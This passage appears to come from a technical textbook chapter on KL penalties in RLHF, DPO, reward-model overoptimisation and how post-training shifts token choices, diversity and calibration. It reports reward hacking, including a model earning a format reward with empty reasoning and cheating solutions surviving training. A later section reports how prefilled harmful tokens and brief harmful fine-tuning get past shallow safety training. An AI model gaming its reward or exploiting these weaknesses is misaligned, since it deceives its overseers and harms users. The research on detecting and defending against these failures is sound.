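The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it preserves variety. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected score produces only the highest-scoring response, or several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, because any probability given to a lower-scoring response reduces the expected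 score.

Clipping does not directly serve any of these purposes. For the token whose probability drifted from 0.10 to 0.62, the log-ratio to the reference model is 1.82, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.18 from the reward each time the policy samples that token. But the penalty does not limit how far the policy can move, because a large enough gain in score can outweigh it.

Choosing $\beta$ takes some trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed values of 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarisation tasks. On other tasks, they found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances from the original model, so they adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most 2% per step, to reach a target distance of 6 nats for vivid text and 10 for happy text. Values of $\beta$ from different projects are hard to compare, because the best policy depends only on the ratio of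 score to $\beta$. Dividing all scores by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 10.

### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty, the quantity to maximise for a prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

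where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the score gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and putting that into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

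For the 91 prompt with $\beta = 1$, we multiply the reference probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 by $e^0$, $e^1$, $e^1$ and $e^3$. This gives 0.30, 0.82, 0.82 and 2.01. We then divide each by their sum, 3.94, to get the column for $\beta = 1$.

| | Score | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.08 | almost 0 |
| Yes, with a reason | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | almost 0 |
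| No | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | almost 0 |
| No, with a reason | 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.51 | almost 1 |
| First token "No" | | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.72 | almost 1 |
| Expected score | | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.00 |
| KL in nats | | 0 | 0.004 | 0.57 | 2.30 |

At the optimum for $\beta = 1$, every response has the same reward after the penalty. "No" with a reason gets 3 − 1.63 = 1.37, and "Yes" alone gets 0 + 1.37 = 1.37, where the added 1.37 is a bonus. Because the rewards are equal, the expected update is zero, and the policy can stop changing while it still produces all four responses.

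"Yes" with a reason and "No" alone also end up equally likely. A single policy-gradient step had given them different probabilities, but the optimum weights each response only by its own score and reference probability.

The penalty does not correct the reward model's error of scoring a false reason above a bare "Yes". After "Yes", the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$ gives a false reason 73% of the time, up from 50%.

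*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, under the penalty, a response with a reference probability of zero can never gain any. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but very rare responses are still hard to make likely. At $\beta = 1$, a reward 3 points higher than another response's multiplies the odds between them by only about 20, which makes little difference to a response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts.

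Training may stop well short of the optimum. For a task with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each distance from the original model. After a run of the usual length, the policy's reward was still well below this estimate, though further training closed most of the gap.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly new evidence supports it, and then normalises. Korbak and colleagues treat the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Maximising the penalised reward is then the same as minimising the trained model's divergence from this posterior, a standard statistical technique called variational inference.

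At $\beta = 1$, the evidence favours "No" with a reason over "No" alone by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same odds that a person would choose the answer with a reason. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is e²⁰, as if ten independent comparisons had all given the same evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a penalty near zero amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth.

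Korbak and colleagues favor this interpretation because it separates the question of which distribution a developer wants from the question of how to reach it. The developer could use policy gradients, or sample from the original model and discard unacceptable responses. The separation also makes it easier to tell whether the developer chose a bad distribution or failed to reach a good one.

Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework at all. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty degenerates, while a method that minimises a different divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. This is a good argument that the penalty belongs in the objective from the start. It is a weaker argument about training, since PPO and similar methods still have to estimate a noisy gradient from samples, whatever the target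 is called. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings and doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in practice. The score is also evidence only insofar as the reward model is right, and the formula gives wrong scores the same weight as correct ones.

### Logits as predictions, and training without a reward model

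The optimum also has a token-level form. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use it to interpret a language model's logits. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward after taking an action in a state. Under the penalty, the Q-function of the best policy satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

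where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, and $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. The best policy is $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$, which is a softmax over $Q^*/\beta$. The logits of an optimally trained model, multiplied by $\beta$, are therefore its predictions of total future reward, apart from a constant at each position that the softmax ignores.

In the 91 example with $\beta = 1$, $V^*$ is 0.620 after "Yes" and 1.954 after "No". Adding the logarithms of their reference probabilities, log 0.6 and log 0.4, gives $Q^*$ values of 0.109 for "Yes" and 1.038 for "No". With these as logits, the softmax gives "No" a probability of 0.72, as in the table.

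Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward. This is true even of a model with random weights. The reward may be erratic and unrelated to what anybody wants, so training still has to make it the right one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this from human comparisons alone. It starts from the formula for the score in terms of the best policy, $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z$, which nobody can compute, cancels. With the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, the reward model's loss becomes

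$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. For "No" with a reason against "No" alone, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ has log-ratios of 1.63 and −0.37. The difference is 2, which is exactly the gap in their scores.

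DPO needs no sampling during training. It has the same optimum as penalised reinforcement learning, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons cover the relevant responses. With limited data the two methods can produce different policies, because DPO does not train on the new responses its policy would generate as it changes.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for whole responses, but it also assigns credit to tokens. They show that $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in $V^*$. For "No", that is 1.954 − 1.371 = 0.583, where 1.371 is $V^*$ at the prompt. Zhong and colleagues used this result as the basis for the token rewards they gave to PPO.

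### How far a reward model can be trusted

The penalised objective is highest at $\pi^*$, but the true quality of responses may peak well before the model reaches it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reports the classic measurements of this.

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, because human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score. For the optimisation, they used PPO without a KL penalty and also best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

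The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and have to be fitted. For a given $a$, a larger $b$ puts the peak at a smaller $d$. The peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $\log d = a/b - 1$ for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

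Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so policies could move further from the original model before the gold score fell. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial model. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, like ending training early, and it increased the amount by which the proxy score overstated the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the drift from the initial model. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

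KL divergence from the original model is a poor basis for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for the same improvement, since some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

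The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment does not measure any difference between its scores and what people want. DPO shows the same pattern when GPT-4 judges the responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred a DPO-trained model's responses, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

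### How much distance the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

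The proof uses a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. While $K$ is small, the policy's distance from the original model limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to justify moving further, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$. Under this rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.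 The experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the penalty with other safeguards, tuning each method separately for each model size. Without any safeguard, training usually improved only modestly on the supervised model. A KL penalty did better, and periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy sometimes did better still. Discouraging large gradients, without a KL penalty, worked best in most cases, particularly with weak reward models. These results need not contradict Gao and colleagues, because a penalty that acts like early stopping still helps a run that would otherwise go too far.

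*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but leaves the reward wrong, so the paper recommends correcting the reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The penalty may not even limit the damage if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by splitting the reward model's score into true quality and an error. The probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed distribution, whereas it falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed one, such as the normal.

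Suppose a few odd responses score 1,000 points too high, and the reference model produces one of them once in a million responses. If the policy produces one 1% of the time and otherwise stays the same, its average score rises by about 10 with no improvement in true quality. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because the policy has hardly changed the other 99% of the time. If the reference probability of such responses were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as it would be if the scoring errors had an exponential tail, the same gain would require a divergence of about 9.9 nats.

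Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the scores of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies are in the limit no better than the reference model. But if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without bound as $\beta$ shrinks.

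The first result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them, and capping the reward rules out such policies. The second result assumes that errors in the reward are unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

They also tested two public reward models. Scores for ordinary responses from a Llama chat model appeared roughly normally distributed, while one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one about 1.9 points above the average, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only 0.02. The scores from these reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, which is the safer case. However, a light-tailed score does not guarantee a light-tailed error, and reward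 models for other tasks could behave differently.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, and the choice changes what the model learns. According to Lambert, PPO subtracts each token's penalty from that token's reward, RLOO subtracts the sum of the penalties from the score of the whole response, and GRPO adds each token's penalty to the loss.

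Nobody can compute the divergence over all responses, so programs estimate it from sampled tokens. If $\rho$ is the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its probability under the policy, the two common estimates are

$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

At the optimum for $\beta = 1$, the first token of the 91 example has a $K_1$ of 0.58 for "No" and −0.75 for "Yes", and a $K_3$ of 0.14 for "No" and 0.37 for "Yes". $K_1$ and $K_3$ both average 0.206 when weighted by how often the policy samples each token. Many developers prefer $K_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less.

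*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a correct estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient. When $K_1$ is in the loss, its gradient includes how the sampled token's log-ratio changes with the weights, but not how the probability of sampling that token changes. This gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the original model. When $K_3$ is in the loss, the average gradient is that of the opposite divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the reference model's responses.

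Penalizing the opposite divergence gives a different optimum, $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}} / (\lambda - R)$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If we treat each response about 91 as a single action, "No" with a reason then has a probability of 0.63 at $\beta = 1$, compared with 0.51 under the intended penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$ its probability is 0.96, and the other three responses total 4%. Under the intended penalty, those three would total about one part in 80 million.

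Token-by-token losses also leave out the effect of one token on later penalties. In the example, the divergence at the second token is 0.47 after "No" and only 0.11 after "Yes", but a loss on the first token alone does not include this difference. Tang and Munos found such problems in several public training programs and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations on maths problems with a verifier.

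| Estimate | Place | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K₁ | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| K₃ | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K₃ | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting $K_1$ in the reward worked better than putting $K_3$ in the loss, the other stable option. With $\beta = 0.05$, a Qwen model's results were 6% better with $K_1$ on maths and 19% better on science questions outside the training subject. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy with both options.

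*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in the estimates by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the one the policy sampled.

### Why many runs with verifiers drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty, arguing that RLHF should adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original model, whereas learning long reasoning requires a large move. A rule that checks the final answer is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

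Length probably adds to the problem. If each token of a 10,000-token solution adds 0.02 nats of divergence from the original model, the total is 200 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be 20, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1.

With a verifier, the penalty also preserves the original model's mix of accepted responses. They all earn the same reward, so the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If a tenth of the accepted responses reached the right answer by cheating, a tenth still will at the optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) therefore warns that the penalty is "not a free defense" against cheating and helps only if the original mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce. In one of its experiments, training had made cheating rarer by itself. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8%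 to 82.1%.

Some runs do need the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a $\beta$ of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A coefficient this small hardly changes the optimum, so it probably helped by steadying the updates. The model also learned to earn the reward for correct format while leaving its reasoning section empty, which shows that simple rules can be exploited too.

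Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit when the policy trained on responses from versions of itself up to 20 updates old. A penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ stabilized training that was unstable without one, both with $K_1$ in the reward and with $K_3$ in the loss. Regularly resetting the reference model can apparently close the gap as well, but the penalty then no longer ties the policy to a fixed starting point.

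## What changes in the trained model's next-token choices

Researchers measure what training changed by running the original and trained models on the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. They use the same text because two responses that differ in an early word soon have little in common.

### Chat models and their base models

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the instruction and the chat model's answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the chat model chose next. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

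Llama-2-7b's chat version had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but 77.7% of the tokens it chose were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Facts, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, mostly appeared where the two models had the same first choice. The tokens outside the base model's top three mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The two models differed most at the start of a response. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's list, and near the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

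These figures can make a change look smaller than it is, because the base model predicts each token from text that already contains the chat model's earlier choices. At the optimum for β = 1 in the prime-number example, "No" replaces "Yes" as the most likely first token, and giving a reason becomes more likely than stopping at the second step. If the policy then writes "No, because 91 = 7 × 13.", which is 12 tokens long, the original model would probably also rank the other ten tokens first, since "13" is the obvious continuation of "91 = 7 ×". By this measure 83% of the response is unshifted, although the answer has changed from wrong to right. Ranks also don't reflect changes in the probability of a token that was already first, even a rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

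Lin and colleagues found similarly few shifted tokens in two chat models whose only training after pretraining was supervised fine-tuning, and many of the shifted words were the same. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of training after pretraining in general and doesn't isolate the effect of a reward model. *Nudging* (2024) doesn't isolate it either. It repeated the comparison on larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain.

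If the differences are mostly in style, a good prompt should produce much of the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues gave base models general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt, Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on a test of 1,000 instructions.

### After training with a verifier

Comparisons from 2026 isolate reinforcement learning, but they use verifiers instead of reward models. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained directly from it on maths. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits.

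They measured the difference at each position with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each model from the midpoint between them:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{\text{base}} + \pi_{\text{RL}})$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token probabilities is 0 if the models agree completely and at most log 2, or about 0.69. More than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero after DAPO, and more than 98% after SimpleRL. The changes were largest at the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, throughout the response.

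To test whether these few positions matter, the team let one model write and replaced its token with the other model's choice wherever the two models differed strongly. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

| Main writer | Replacement tokens from | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 26% | under 8.3% |
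| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 45% | under 8.5% |

A few per cent of the tokens therefore account for the whole gain. The base model could continue competently from these tokens, but it could not have found them alone, because the method needs the trained model to determine where to intervene and what to insert. Many of the base model's tokens that ruined a solution might have seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

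Most of the trained model's new choices were also already plausible under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, its top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues call this "selection rather than invention", but add that the rare exceptions may be important, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them.

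Training with GRPO changes different words from those that change in chat models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to a model trained with GRPO and one trained with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO changed much less, and the tokens it shifted involved calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions. Much of the shift from fine-tuning concerned what to say and how to present it. The reward probably explains this difference, since a program that checks only the final answer gives no extra score for a polite opening.

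### Safety training in the first few tokens

Changing only the start of a response can be enough to pass a safety test. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started the base model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because a refusal naturally follows those words.

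Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its responses begin. Suppose the first token of a harmful response has a probability of 0.5, and the rest then follows with a probability of 0.9. If training lowers the first token's probability to 0.0001 and changes nothing else, the probability of the whole response falls from 0.45 to 0.00009. But if the response begins with that token for any other reason, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.9. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama and Gemma chat models, which differed from their base models on harmful texts mainly at the first few tokens.

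Reinforcement learning tends to produce this result because it trains the policy on responses the policy itself samples. Once the policy almost always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful continuation, so training almost never penalizes one. Human demonstrations don't teach the policy to stop partway through a harmful answer either, since people don't normally write half of one and then refuse.

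Such a model is fragile because anything that gets a response past its opening brings back much of the old behaviour. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, in 57%. The model is also vulnerable to further fine-tuning, because this changes the first tokens most. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

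Qi and colleagues propose training on the missing cases. They wrote examples in which a response starts harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, and then turns into a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to recover without learning to write the harmful part. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. When a response began with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42% to 2.8%. When it began with 40, the rate fell from 57% to 4.5%. Attacks that search for a misleading addition to the prompt still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

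This model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, so the team designed a fine-tuning loss that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens. It reduced harmful responses after such an attack from 88.9% to 4.6%, and the model still learned ordinary tasks nearly as well. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use this loss, but it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download and train however they like.

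Later work supports the idea that safety training can reach deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. In three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as strongly in total. Its average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, and it also stayed safer when a response began harmfully. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmful content in the network's internal activity become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. They are easiest to read when the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted. So the information needed to stop is present in the network, but it has too little influence on the next token.

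### Less variety

According to the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, raising the probability of high-scoring responses should make a model's output less varied. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After PPO with a reward model, the summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A third measure of variety, based on how often the summaries contradict each other, showed no real difference.

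In return, the RLHF model performed better than the supervised fine-tuned model on every test set, as judged by GPT-4. Its performance also dropped less between familiar instructions and the hardest ones, which had several steps. But when the summarisation models moved from Reddit posts to news articles, performance dropped by about the same amount with both training methods.

In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of responses and their variety for a single prompt, although the formula implies that it should preserve more of the original variety. The formula describes only the optimum, and training may have stopped well short of it.

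Reinforcement learning is not always the main cause of the loss of diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model through every stage of three kinds of training. The table shows how each stage changed the average difference in meaning between 16 responses to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's average.

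| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model was trained on reasoning from only two other models, which may explain why it lost so much variety early, while the Instruct model was trained on more varied sources. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all its variety, but it also changed less in other ways. Its variants solved 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, and GPT-4.1 mini chose its stories over the base model's only about half the time. The reinforcement learning here used verifiers, so these results don't contradict what Kirk and colleagues found with a reward model.

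Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from removing wrong answers, which also vary. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In story writing, the Think and Instruct models beat the base model more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the trained models used a wider range of words.

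### Confidence and correctness

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the best-known evidence that later training makes calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

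The reason lies in what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that for some type of question the answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. As in pretraining, cross-entropy favours a probability of 0.7 for A. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 instead, and the policy chooses A with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

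The expected reward is highest at $p = 1$, where the policy always answers A but is still right only 70% of the time. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ only lowers the best $p$ to 0.99. The probability now sets how often the policy answers A and no longer estimates how likely A is to be correct.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was badly miscalibrated. The type of loss is probably not the only cause, since *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence of overconfidence after instruction tuning too. Reward models can also add bias, as those used in PPO often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their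 Own Responses*, 2026).

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 21.2 percentage points for GPT-4o, and 25.2 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Using a pretrained model to adjust their confidence, without any correct answers, cut these gaps to 7.0 and 5.4 points. Much of the lost information can therefore be recovered from a base model.

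### A small share of the weights

The changes also look small inside the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that changed were spread over nearly all parts of the network. When the team repeated the training but updated only these weights, they got almost the same model, and it did at least as well on tests. The team suggests that most weights stay the same mainly because the training text is close to what the policy already produces.

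Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that most of this sparsity is only apparent. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than a fixed amount. This test is unreliable because developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. With a stricter test, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with a verifier. When they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which it mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage.

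*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why a weight's bfloat16 value can stay the same after an update. About 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient at each step, but bfloat16 can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is 0.00008. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so the bfloat16 value changes only after about 26 updates in the same direction. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small updates add up.

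Rounding may not be the whole explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods, and the changed weights overlapped more than they would by chance. The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because each weight can affect many tokens.

### Selection or new ability

Feedback might only make some of the model's existing behaviours more likely, or it might teach new ones. In the first case, the trained model's next-token choices should already be fairly likely under the original model, and the original model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. If feedback teaches new behaviours, the trained model should solve some problems that the original can't solve in any number of attempts.

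The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied it to models trained with verifiers on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but fewer with many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions added new reasoning patterns. Olmo 3's results on GSM8K, an easier test, are consistent with this. All its versions solved 94% to 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, although the base model solved only 56% on the first try and the Think model 93%.

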